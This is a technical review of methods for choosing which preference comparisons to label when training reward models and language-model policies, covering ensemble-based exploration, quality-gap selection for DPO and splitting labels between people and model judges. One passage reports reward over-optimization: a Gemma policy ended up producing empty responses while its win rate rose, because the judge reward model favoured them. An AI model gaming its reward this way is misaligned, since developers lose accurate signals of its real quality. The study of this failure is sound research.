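Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, applied an epistemic neural network to comparisons of text. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 responses, and a selection rule chose one of the 4,950 possible pairs. The reward model had ten heads on Gemini Nano's frozen backbone. Training penalized each head for moving away from its own random starting weights. This penalty, used in place of prior networks, helps keep the heads different from one another.

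The labels came from a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's human comparisons. It sampled each label using the Bradley-Terry probability, so the labels were noisy, like people's. When it labeled the same pair twice, the labels matched about 62% of the time, almost as often as raters and researchers agreed in Anthropic's project.

The rule that worked best, double Thompson sampling, picks the two responses as follows:

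1. Pick one head at random and take the response it scores highest.
2. Pick a head at random again and take the response that this one scores highest.
3. If the two responses are the same, repeat the second step. After 30 failed attempts, take a random response instead.

Each response therefore has some chance of being the best. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, a 2018 survey, credits the method to a 2016 paper by Wu and Liu and adds that the original version also ruled out options that were unlikely to win.

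Dwaracherla and colleagues compared this method with three others. The first chose two responses at random. The second favored responses with high predicted rewards and ignored uncertainty. The third, called infomax, chose the pair for which the heads' predicted probabilities varied most, as Christiano's team had done in 2017.

To measure progress, the researchers had Gemini Nano write 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts. The trained reward model picked the best of the 100, and the simulated rater compared it with an ordinary response from Gemini Nano. With double Thompson sampling, the reward model needed about a tenth as many labels to reach the level it reached with 30,000 labels on random pairs. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. The results are averages over five runs.

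The following invented scores show why infomax can waste labels.

| Response | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| B | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| C | 0 | −2 |
| D | −2 | 0 |

The heads disagree most about C and D. One gives C an 88% chance of winning and the other gives it 12%, a variance of 0.145. For A and B, the two heads' probabilities are 62% and 38%, a variance of only 0.015. Infomax would therefore select C and D, although both heads score them well below A and B. The same problem arose with the robot whose reward models disagreed about two ways of lying on the ground. Double Thompson sampling would select A and B.

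Some of the advantage over random pairs has little to do with uncertainty. The test depends on finding the best of 100 responses, and only about 10% of random pairs include one of the top five. Double Thompson sampling also clearly beat the rule that favored high predicted rewards, which is better evidence that the uncertainty estimates helped, because that rule concentrated labels on good responses too. The reward model with ten heads predicted individual choices about as well as the one with a single head, so the ensemble was not simply more accurate.

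The researchers did not train the policy in this experiment, so it could not learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Thompson sampling also did poorly in another test, where researchers did train policies.

### Uncertain near-duplicates

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, used the same stored human comparisons of summaries as Gleave and Irving. They trained an ensemble of small networks on the output of a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters. A program selected comparisons in batches of 320 and retrained the ensemble after each batch.

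They first tried the information rule from Houlsby and colleagues and found that it selected many comparisons between summaries of the same post. The training data covers only about 14,000 posts, with more than six comparisons for each on average. If the networks disagree about two summaries of an unusual post, they will probably disagree about its other summaries too. One label might resolve much of that disagreement, but the program doesn't retrain until the batch is complete, so it keeps choosing the same post. Only about 70% of the posts in a typical batch were distinct, and some appeared more than ten times in the first batch.

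Their method, BAL-PM, adds a term that increases the entropy of the selected prompts, which here measures how widely they are spread. With their settings, and leaving out a constant, the score of a comparison is

expected information + 0.01 × [log D − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)].

D is proportional to the distance from the prompt to its 13th-nearest neighbor in the whole pool, measured in the language model's features, so a prompt unlike most others gets a higher score. n is the number of prompts already selected within that distance, including earlier selections of the same prompt. The first such selection lowers the score by 0.01, and the second by another 0.005.

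Suppose three comparisons about one post have expected information of 0.050, 0.049 and 0.048, and a fourth comparison, about another post, has 0.045. The information rule would choose all three comparisons about the first post before the fourth. If D is the same for both posts, BAL-PM chooses the first comparison, then lowers the second one's score from 0.049 to 0.039, so it chooses the fourth comparison next. This only requires updating a count after each choice, which takes far less computation than retraining the ensemble 320 times.

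BAL-PM matched random sampling with 33% fewer labels on test summaries from Reddit, and with 68% fewer on those from news articles, which were not in the training data. The information rule alone was no better than random sampling on Reddit but helped on news. With about 24,000 labels, BAL-PM matched a model trained on the full dataset. The reduction in labels on Reddit was almost the same, 31% to 33%, with base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

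Performance fell when Melo and colleagues removed either the information term or the entropy term from the score. It also fell considerably when they replaced expected information with total uncertainty, which includes disagreement among raters.

They suggest that redundancy helps explain why the 2022 rules failed, but it probably wasn't the main reason. Gleave and Irving chose each comparison from a fresh random set of 16, and two comparisons of the same post would rarely appear together in such a small set. The difference between the two teams' ensembles may have mattered more.

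The evidence for BAL-PM is based entirely on labels from people, an advantage over most other work in this area, but it shows only how well the ensemble predicts stored choices. Melo and colleagues did not train a language model on the resulting scores, although better predictions led to better policies in a toy simulation. They warn that the entropy term may favor nonsensical prompts if these are scattered far from everything else.

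### Small heads need a good backbone

Both methods kept the backbone frozen. This saves computation, but the heads must then use features from a model that has not learned to judge responses.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Two use a frozen backbone, one with an ensemble of small heads and one with the width formula from Das's team. The other two also adjust the backbone, one with an ensemble and one with dropout. The researchers scored each method by how often it was confident and right, with a penalty for being confident and wrong.

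No method was best in every case. The two methods with a frozen backbone did worse than the others when the backbone was a general language model, but improved considerably when it came from a reward model already trained on about 26 million comparisons. This is useful to a developer who has such a model, though someone with 26 million comparisons has less need to save labels. The study doesn't test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to a better choice of queries.

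### Updating the policy after every 64 choices

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, combined selection with a policy that keeps learning. Several of them had worked on the 2024 experiment. The policy was a Gemma model, from Google's family of open models, with 9 billion parameters. They used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, programming, mathematics and science, and kept another 1,000 for the final evaluation. The program repeats these steps:

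1. It takes the next 64 prompts, and the current policy writes 16 responses to each.
2. For each prompt, 100 heads predict the rater's choice for all 120 pairs of responses. The program sends the simulated rater the pair for which these predictions vary most.
3. The reward model trains on the 64 choices.
4. The policy trains on the reward model's scores for these prompts, and then for a new batch of 64 prompts.

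The selection rule is infomax, which had performed worse than double Thompson sampling two years earlier. Asghari and colleagues don't compare the two, so it is unclear whether double Thompson sampling would have done better here too. Infomax may suit a changing policy better, because as the policy improves, it generates fewer bad responses to send for feedback.

Each of the 100 heads has its own prior network, which keeps it different from the others. A separate main head provides the scores that train the policy. The backbone learns along with the main head but stays frozen while the other heads train. These additions make the reward model less than 5% larger.

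The fourth step also needed a change to the usual training formula. If p is the reward model's probability that the first response in a pair beats the second, the program adjusts the policy's probability of writing the first response in proportion to

p − 0.5 + ε,

where ε is a small positive number that the researchers call an affirmative nudge. The program uses every pair in both orders. If p is 0.8 in one order, it is 0.2 in the other, so without the nudge the two adjustments are 0.3 and −0.3. If ε were 0.05, they would be 0.35 and −0.25.

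Without the nudge, online training went well for a while and then collapsed. Stopping early or learning more slowly avoided the collapse but gave a worse policy. The collapse may happen because making a bad response less likely doesn't determine which other text becomes more likely, and some of that text may be even worse. The nudge puts more weight on raising the probability of responses the policy has written.

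The researchers also replaced the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model with a penalty for moving away from a running average of the policy's own recent weights. The policy can therefore end up far from where it began if it moves gradually.

### How much of the gain comes from selection

Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms, which they call offline RLHF, periodic RLHF, online RLHF and information-directed exploration.

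| Algorithm | Model that writes the responses | Pair sent to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Random |
| Periodic | A new policy after every 25,600 choices | Random |
| Online | A policy updated after every 64 choices | Random two of 16 |
| Information-directed exploration | A policy updated after every 64 choices | Highest variance of 120 pairs |

The last two algorithms differ mainly in how they choose the pair, so comparing them shows the effect of selection. The reward model for exploration also had a more complex main head, but the researchers report that such a head did not improve the other algorithms. The difference between offline and online RLHF shows the combined effect of continuous updates, the nudge and the other changes that made the updates work.

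All three alternatives did much better than offline RLHF, and exploration did best. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. At the rate Dubois's team paid crowdworkers, $300 per 1,000 labels, this would reduce the cost from $60,000 to less than $6,000. Asghari and colleagues say that earlier studies of active selection reported twofold to fivefold savings on narrower sets of prompts.

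The tenfold saving compares the first algorithm with the last, so it includes the benefits of both online learning and selection. The paper plots a curve for each algorithm but doesn't state how much selection saved by itself. The newsletter *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* notes that periodic and online RLHF helped but still fell short of exploration. Selection therefore made a difference in this simulation, but by itself it probably saved much less than nine tenths of the labels.

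This is still a strong result for selection, because the random baseline was strong too. The random pairs in online RLHF came from the current policy, so they were relevant to what it was learning, like the recent clips in the experiments by Hu's team.

### The most and least informative pairs

Asghari and colleagues show some of the pairs that their rule ranks highest and lowest. One prompt asks whether a comment about getting water from foods such as lettuce and berries is positive or negative. The rule ranked "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." as the least informative pair, and "positive" and "Neutral." as the most informative. A rater has almost no basis for choosing between the first two, but must decide which answer is right to choose between the second two.

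Another prompt is about why the US government restricted private ownership of gold in 1933. The responses in the least informative pair gave the same explanation in nearly the same words, while those in the most informative pair had the same conclusion but different reasoning.

The researchers chose these pairs using the reward model's starting weights, before training it on any labels. At that stage, the heads are random functions of the backbone's features, so they will usually disagree more about two responses with very different features. The examples therefore mostly show that the rule avoids near-identical responses. A much simpler program that picked dissimilar texts might have chosen pairs like these. As labels accumulate, the heads should increasingly agree about differences that the rater has already judged, and the rule should select pairs that differ in other ways.

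It would also be worth comparing choosing responses by uncertainty with choosing the two most dissimilar responses. If choosing by dissimilarity worked nearly as well, developers could save labels without estimating uncertainty.

### The projected thousandfold saving

The paper's best-known number is a saving of 1,000 times, meaning that exploration with a million labels would match offline RLHF with a billion. This is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each algorithm's results,

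win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. They extended both curves and compared the numbers of labels needed for the same win rate. For offline RLHF, a billion labels is 5,000 times as many as the 200,000 in the experiment.

Small errors in the fit would change the projected saving considerably. For the saving to grow from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline RLHF. If that ratio were 10% smaller, the saving at a million labels would be about 430 times.

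The formula also assumes that both algorithms will eventually win nearly every comparison. The saving could be much smaller if exploration levelled off earlier, or larger if only offline RLHF levelled off earlier. In the 2024 experiment, the win rates of all the methods seemed to level off. Unlike the tenfold saving, which was measured, the thousandfold saving is a guess about what would happen with far more data.

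### One model as rater and examiner

A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro both supplied all the labels and scored the finished policies, so learning its errors would raise a policy's win rate. All four algorithms could benefit from this, but exploration could benefit more because it is designed to learn the rater's preferences as quickly as possible.

The simulated rater chose between responses at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model, which is more realistic than always picking the response with the higher score. Google had trained the rater on real human feedback. It was much larger than the 9-billion-parameter policy, so the policy had to learn preferences more complex than its own reward model could easily represent. But the rater represented a single set of preferences, whereas human raters may differ in theirs.

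If people did the labeling, the program would have to wait for each batch of labels before updating. At five minutes per comparison, 64 raters working at the same time could finish 20,000 comparisons in about 26 hours. That is feasible, but it would again be difficult to catch careless raters in time, as Ziegler's team found. Asghari and colleagues also don't give enough detail for others to reproduce their algorithms exactly.

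The rule can choose only among the responses that the policy writes. If all 16 make the same mistake, no pair will reveal it. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes changing what the policy writes by adding a bonus to the reward for responses in areas where the program has collected little data. The policy then learns to produce more of them. This could uncover better responses, but the raters would have to read more experimental ones.

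The program also took the prompts in random order and requested one comparison for each, even when all 16 responses were nearly identical and labeling the most informative pair added very little information. Melo's team needed at least a third fewer labels because they chose prompts as well as pairs, but their prompts included many duplicates, while the 200,000 in the Gemma experiment were all different. Asghari and colleagues leave the selection of prompts to future work.

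## Since 2024: Quality gaps against random sampling in preference training

The ensembles of 2024 to 2026 chose queries that would teach a reward model something new. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so the two texts in each pair matter as well as the label. Several teams have chosen pairs for this kind of training by the size of the quality gap between the responses, with conflicting results. In one large experiment, two rules that favor wide gaps improved the policy more than twice as much as random sampling. In another, an older rule that also favors wide gaps had no consistent advantage over random sampling.

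### Pairs on which the policy is confident

In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) trained one small language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone and another to summarize Reddit posts. In each round, they drew a few thousand prompts, and the model being trained wrote two responses to each. A selection rule picked 128 of the pairs, and GPT-4 chose the better response in each. They then retrained the model from its starting point on all the labels collected so far.

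Their rule has two parts, which they tested separately and together. One part favors prompts on which the policy has high entropy. The program estimates this by having the policy write eight responses and averaging −log of their probabilities. The other part favors pairs with a large margin,

|β log(π(y1)/π_ref(y1)) − β log(π(y2)/π_ref(y2))|,

which is the difference between the scores that DPO implies for the two responses. The rule from Ji's team does the reverse and requests a label when this difference is small.

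The table gives win rates against the starting model for film reviews, and against human-written summaries for Reddit posts.

| Task and number of labels | Random | Entropy | Margin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit posts, 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Reddit posts, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

The margin rule gained 1 to 6 points after the first round. On film reviews, its lead was more than three times the standard error over nine runs, and the combined rule did as well with 512 labels as random sampling did with 768. Entropy alone made little difference. No rule stood out in the first round. The margin rule could hardly have helped then, because π and π_ref are the same model before training, so every margin is 0.

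Muldrew and colleagues wanted to find pairs on which the policy is confident and wrong, since DPO gives these the most weight. They found many, but a large margin can also mean that the policy is confident and right. At a margin of 3 points, DPO's weight is 0.95 if the policy is wrong and 0.05 if it is right. If the policy is wrong on 30% of such pairs, their average weight is 0.32, less than the 0.5 that a pair with no margin always gets. The average exceeds 0.5 only if the policy is wrong on more than half of them, which should stop happening as it learns. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from something else, such as clearer differences between the two texts.

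In *ActiveDPO*, Lin and colleagues tested the same rule on larger models. It did well on Gemma 2B but did worse than random sampling on Llama 2 7B. They suggest that the rule helps while the implied scores are inaccurate, but later starts selecting pairs that the policy already orders correctly.

Their rule selects pairs unlike those already labelled. For each response, the program computes the gradient of the implied score, or how the score would change with each of the policy's weights. The difference between the pair's two gradients replaces z in the width formula from Das's team. Longer texts tend to have smaller gradients, so the program rescales every gradient to the same magnitude to avoid favoring short responses.

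This rule generally scored highest on summaries and long answers to questions, with 50 labels per round. However, the reward model that supplied the labels also scored the results, and one baseline, the rule from Das's team, had to use old responses while the others used fresh ones. Lin and colleagues add that selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger models and on very noisy data.

### Learning from two weak responses

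*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that a policy can learn from the difference between two responses even if both are worse than what it already writes. The simplest experiment counted bold headings instead of judging quality, and started with a Llama model that wrote 5.9 headings per response.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitating responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
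| DPO, preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, with 3 headings in both responses | 6.1 |

Imitation pulled the model toward its examples. DPO trained it to go from 2 headings to 3, and it kept adding them until it reached 81 and nearly every word was a heading. The experiment shows that the effect is strong but also dangerous, since nobody would want that many headings.

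The researchers then applied the idea to Tulu 3, whose developers had paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score responses to 271,000 prompts. They kept the prompts but took responses from two small models, the 3-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, and always labelled the larger model's response as the better one. Training on these pairs raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. The larger of the two small models scored only 57.5.

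The size rule labelled these pairs without a judge reading them. When Geng and colleagues later had GPT-4o judge each pair separately, its labels matched the size rule's 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, no better than training on the size rule's labels.

They also prove a version of the result for a simple classifier. Each model is a vector, and a is the cosine of the angle between its vector and the true one, so that its accuracy is 1 − arccos(a)/π. A student learns to prefer a better teacher's answers to a worse teacher's. This moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' vectors, which always points partly in the true direction. With enough dimensions and a suitable amount of training, the student very probably improves if

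(a_better − a_worse) × (1 − a_student²) > a_student × overlap,

where the overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's errors.

If the teachers are 67% and 60% accurate (cosines of 0.5 and 0.3) and the student is 86% accurate (cosine of 0.9), the left side is 0.038. If the errors point in random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions, the right side is typically about 0.005 in size, so two poor teachers can improve a much better student. In 100 dimensions it is typically about 0.05, which could cancel the benefit. Language models trained on much the same web pages may share many errors, so assuming random directions is optimistic for them.

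The researchers trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models to see how wide the quality gap should be. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings made the policy worse than it was before training. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model's response was preferred over one from the 32- or 14-billion model. The researchers suspect that both responses in these pairs were much better than the policy's own, and that DPO made both less likely.

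### Thirty source models, one comparison per prompt

Using the same two models for every prompt avoids the need for labels but ignores how well each model did on a particular prompt. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze and colleagues instead predicted the quality gap for each prompt. They used 30 source models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, and an ensemble of 20 small heads predicted the scores and their error bars.

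Suppose the predicted scores of three responses are 2.0 ± 0.2 for A, 1.8 ± 0.2 for B and −1.0 ± 0.3 for C. The highest plausible probability that A beats B uses the top of A's range and the bottom of B's. The difference is 2.2 − 1.6 = 0.6, which gives 0.65 under Bradley-Terry. The lowest uses the bottom of A's range and the top of B's. That difference is 1.8 − 2.0 = −0.2, which gives 0.45. The interval between the two probabilities is 0.20 wide.

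| Pair | Highest probability that the first wins | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| A and C | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| B and C | 0.96 | 0.06 |

A rule that selects the pair with the most uncertain outcome picks A and B. Double Thompson sampling nearly always does too, because C never looks like the best response. Of the two new rules, DeltaUCB picks A and C, the pair with the highest probability in the middle column. The other, double reversed Thompson sampling, draws a random score for each response from within its error bar and takes the response with the highest score, then draws again and takes the one with the lowest. It always picks C, pairing it with A seven times in eight and with B otherwise.

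The gap between A and C is less certain in points (± 0.5) than the gap between A and B (± 0.4), but C is so far behind that the extra uncertainty hardly affects which one wins.

Melikidze and colleagues built a dataset of about 60,000 comparisons with each rule. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy on each dataset with DPO and averaged its scores on four tests, covering mathematics, following precise instructions, truthfulness and a judge model's preferences. They also trained a separate reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. All scores run from 0 to 1. Before training, the policy scored 0.506 and the reward model 0.290.

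| Selection rule | Average quality of the preferred response | Average quality of the rejected response | Policy's gain | Reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
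| Best and worst of all 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Large Qwen 3 model over a small one | 4.55 | 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

With 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons, the two gap-seeking rules produced better policies than random sampling did with 60,000. They also clearly beat random sampling on three other prompt sets.

In the first and last rows, the preferred responses were equally good on average, but the policy gained about three times as much from the fixed Qwen pairing, whose rejected responses were worse. A wide quality gap therefore seems to matter more here than finding an excellent response. The fixed pairing also contrasts the same two writing styles every time, which may make it easier to learn from.

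Much of the average gain came from one test, AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model decides which response is better. The two new rules gained 0.259 and 0.281 on that test, compared with 0.077 for random sampling. Without it, their advantage is smaller, with average gains of 0.083 and 0.067 against 0.036 for random sampling.

The rules ranked differently for the reward model than for the policy. The fixed Qwen pairing, which was best for the policy, was by far the worst for the reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. Choosing the most uncertain pair was worse than random sampling for the policy but about as good for the reward model, where the difference of 0.019 was just below the researchers' threshold for significance.

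The new rules' lead on the reward-model test is also doubtful. When the researchers repeated the two rules with five random seeds, the reward model's average gains were 0.277 and 0.282, almost the same as the 0.278 for random sampling in the main experiment. The policy's gains fell only to 0.114 and 0.101. The researchers had tuned the rules' settings on the same tests, which may have slightly inflated the main results.

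The label savings also don't count the work other developers had done to train the strong reward model under the ensemble's heads. Because of that model, the program was good at recognizing bad responses from the start. A developer in a specialized field might have no such model.

### The margin rule on newer models

Oh and colleagues retested the 2024 entropy-and-margin rule on newer policies with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The current policy generated every candidate response and learned from the labels as they came in. Their experiments covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, and they usually ran each version three times.

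Their tables contain 27 comparisons of the rule with random sampling. Random sampling had the higher average win rate in 17 and the rule in 10, a split that chance could easily produce. Random sampling was ahead in all six comparisons judged by GPT-5 models. When GPT-5 itself judged responses to general instructions, the model trained on randomly sampled examples beat the starting model 54.7% of the time. The model trained on the rule's selections did so 49.0% of the time, which is no improvement.

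Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the rule, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random sampling. The extra three minutes are a serious drawback when a program supplies the labels, but they would matter much less with human raters, who can take longer than that to compare two summaries carefully.

The rule seemed to help most with Gemma 2B, which sometimes collapsed during harmlessness training. With two of the judges, random sampling lowered Gemma's accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 and 12.4 points on average, while the rule left it almost unchanged. But results varied enormously between runs, and a single collapse in three runs would produce the 9.6-point drop. On general instructions with the Skywork judge, Gemma lost over 9 points with either method, so the evidence that the rule prevents collapse is weak.

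Win rates did not reveal these failures. In one harmlessness run, an extreme case of over-optimization, Gemma's responses averaged 206 characters at the start, and all 16 sampled at the end were empty. Its win rate still rose from 50% to over 70%, because the reward model used as judge scored empty responses above ordinary answers.

### Why the results conflict

The best-supported explanation is the source of the responses. Melikidze and colleagues repeated double reversed Thompson sampling with fewer source models. The policy's gain was 0.112 with all 30, 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest, and only 0.017 with the 15 largest. Without weak models, the rule had few pairs with wide quality gaps to choose from. Oh and colleagues generated all their candidates with one policy, so quality probably varied much less. This explanation still needs a direct test, because the smaller pools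 had no random baseline and neither team tried the new rules on a single policy's responses.

The two kinds of rule also measure different gaps. DeltaUCB uses the quality predicted by a separate reward model, while the margin rule uses the policy's own implied scores, which reflect what the policy has already learned. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, DPO began only after the dataset was complete, so every pair started with a weight of 0.5, however wide its quality gap. In later rounds of online training, a pair with a large margin may already have a weight near 0.05. This difference follows from the DPO formula, but how much it contributes to the conflicting results is conjecture.

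Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models learn so much before preference training that random examples are enough to adjust their style. This would fit the 2024 gains, which came from models with fewer than a billion parameters, and Lin and colleagues' observation about larger models. It can't be the whole explanation, because the 8-billion-parameter policy in *ActiveUltraFeedback* was also modern and benefited greatly from selection. Nobody has yet tested the idea at the scale of the leading commercial models.

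Weak judges don't explain the poor results either, since the margin rule did no better when GPT-5 supplied the labels.

The training method makes a large difference. Melikidze and colleagues tested this directly by training policies on the same datasets with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO that learn from comparisons with different formulas.

| Selection rule | Gain with DPO | Gain with IPO | Gain with SimPO |
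|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |

The advantage of double reversed Thompson sampling over random sampling shrank from 0.081 with DPO to 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO. The SimPO gap was no larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was also 0.015. Random pairs with SimPO beat every selection rule with DPO, although most of that gain came from AlpacaEval 2. Selection still saved labels, because the new rules came close to their best results with much less data. But a developer with 60,000 comparisons might gain more from changing the training method than from changing the selection rule.

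Finally, the teams measured different things. Scores on the general benchmarks that Oh and colleagues used never rose by more than 2.6 points in any setting, so those benchmarks could reveal damage but little improvement. The largest gains in *ActiveUltraFeedback* were on truthfulness and a judge's preferences. It is unknown how much of the conflict would disappear if both teams used the same tests.

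### Near-ties for a reward model, clear gaps for a policy

The most informative pairs for estimating a reward are close in quality but different in content. DPO also uses each pair as an example of what to write more often and what to write less often.

In the first step of DPO training, a label on a pair of responses with a quality gap of 3 points is roughly 140 times as valuable as a label on a pair with a gap of 0.2, if raters follow Bradley-Terry. Both pairs have a weight of 0.5. On the close pair, 55% of labels push the policy toward the better response and 45% push it away, a net push of 10%. On the clear pair, the net push is 91%, about nine times as much. Moving the same amount of probability to the better response also improves quality 15 times as much on the clear pair, because the gap is 15 times as wide.

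A judge that never makes a mistake removes the factor of nine but leaves the factor of 15. This may be why rules that chose close pairs failed in *ActiveUltraFeedback* despite the judge's firm answers. The calculation assumes that both pairs generalize equally well to other prompts, which may not be true of real texts.

Pairs with a clear quality gap should become less useful as training continues. DPO gives less weight to pairs that the policy already orders correctly, and a policy that has stopped writing terrible responses gains little from more examples of them. Further improvement then depends on distinguishing good responses from slightly better ones.

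This would also explain the mixed record of double Thompson sampling. It worked well for Dwaracherla's team, whose reward model had to find the best of 100 responses, and poorly for Melikidze and colleagues, who trained the policy on the selected pairs. A reward model that has to choose among strong responses needs training on comparisons between strong responses. But the method did worse than random sampling on RewardBench 2, so strong pairs alone don't make a reward model good at everything. A developer could start with pairs that differ clearly in quality and move to closer pairs as the policy improves, but none of these experiments tried that.

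In all of these experiments, the training labels came from model judges, reward models or a rule about model size. Choosing pairs with clear gaps should also work well with human raters, who agree more often when one response is plainly better. But those pairs also need a human label least. DeltaUCB would send A and C to a rater although the reward model already gives A at least a 92% chance of winning, and Geng and colleagues got their results without human raters. If a program can pick the winner of a clear pair, the developer can keep that pair for training and use the human label for a pair the program can't decide.

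## Since 2024: Dividing the examples between people and models

A judge model can label thousands of comparisons for a few dollars, so a developer no longer has to leave most of a pool unlabeled. But people's time is still scarce, so the developer has to decide which labels should come from them.

Researchers were already studying this question in 2008, when they introduced proactive learning. Active learning usually assumes a single labeller who never makes mistakes, answers every question and charges the same for each. Proactive learning drops these assumptions. Labellers may be wrong, refuse to answer or charge more for harder questions. The program chooses the example and the labeller together to get the most from its budget.

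Dubois's team reported that a label costs 30 cents from a crowdworker and 1.2 cents from a judge model. If both would be right about an easy pair 95% of the time, the judge is the better buy. Suppose that on a harder pair the crowdworker would be right 75% of the time and the judge 55%. For a learner with no idea of the answer, the crowdworker's label provides 0.19 bits of information and the judge's 0.007, so the crowdworker provides 26 times as much information for 25 times the price. The pair should go to the crowdworker, because 25 labels from the same judge would mostly repeat the same verdict.

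### Sending people the labels that look wrong

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had GPT-4o label whole datasets and then looked for the labels it had probably got wrong. They used Anthropic's 161,000 comparisons of assistant responses and the 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries from Stiennon's team. One round works as follows:

1. A reward model trains on the current labels and then scores the same pairs. The program ranks the pairs by the score of the response labelled as better minus the score of the other one.
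2. At the top of the ranking, the reward model strongly agrees with the label. At the very bottom it disagrees just as strongly, and the program reverses those labels without asking anyone.
3. Raters label pairs in the low part of the ranking, starting where the automatic reversals stop.
4. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the model labels from higher up. The program leaves out the doubtful ones in between.

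In each round, human labels cover 4% of a random quarter of the dataset, or 1% of the whole. The reward model from the last round then labels the entire dataset, and a policy trains on those labels with DPO.

The experiment used stored human choices instead of collecting new labels. The researchers trained a reward model on all of these choices and reversed every choice that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25% of Anthropic's data and 20% of the summaries. Every "human" label therefore matches the reward model's predictions. The researchers reasoned that many stored choices were mistakes and that their method would have selected those pairs in particular.

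Accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with such labels for 6% of Anthropic's data, and from 78.8% to 88.0% with such labels for 7% of the summaries. Real raters are much less predictable, as Anthropic's reward model matched them on at most 74% of comparisons.

The table gives the trained policies' win rates against the same model before DPO, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

| Labels used for DPO | Anthropic's data | Reddit summaries |
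|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Altered human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Original human labels for every pair | 51.0% | 59.4% |

A language model judged the policies trained on the altered labels to be better than those trained on the original ones, so the reversals probably corrected more mistakes than they introduced. But a language model's preferences may be closer to a reward model's than people's are.

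Random human labels achieved little because GPT-4o was already right about three quarters of the time. Checking a random 6% of pairs would correct only about 1.5% of the labels. Even perfectly targeted checks could correct no more than 6%, so most of the 15-point gain on Anthropic's data must come from the reward model generalizing from those corrections to other pairs.

This depended on removing the doubtful model labels. In a test with the weaker GPT-4o mini as the first labeller, Xu and colleagues kept every model label and counted each human label once. After five rounds, accuracy on Anthropic's data rose only from 75.0% to 75.8%. When they removed the doubtful labels and counted each human label more than once, it reached 87.7%.

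### Which examples need a person

*RLTHF* sends a pair to a person if the reward model detects nothing that clearly favors one response, or if the pair's label conflicts with the pattern in the rest of the data. These criteria don't show what the difficult pairs are about.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV, a cheap judge that returns a probability for each verdict without writing any text. When JEV's confidence was low, the program passed the pair of answers to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which costs 277 times as much. The second judge was a model instead of a person, but the results show where a cheap judge needs help. JEV came within three points of GPT-6 Astra on ordinary preferences, where a judge can decide from the text alone. It fell behind by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, programming, mathematics and logic puzzles, where the judge has to work out the answer,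 and by 13.5 points on pairs in which the wrong answer was more elaborately written.

The share of difficult pairs varied greatly between tasks. The program passed on 25% of the pairs from RewardBench, a general benchmark of preferences, 65% of those from the harder JudgeBench, and 74% of those from two new sets. The 6% to 7% in *RLTHF* therefore does not show what another project would need. Li and colleagues recommend setting the confidence threshold with about 100 labelled examples from the task. If the developer also allows for chance in such a small sample, the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy drops from about 45% to about 5%.

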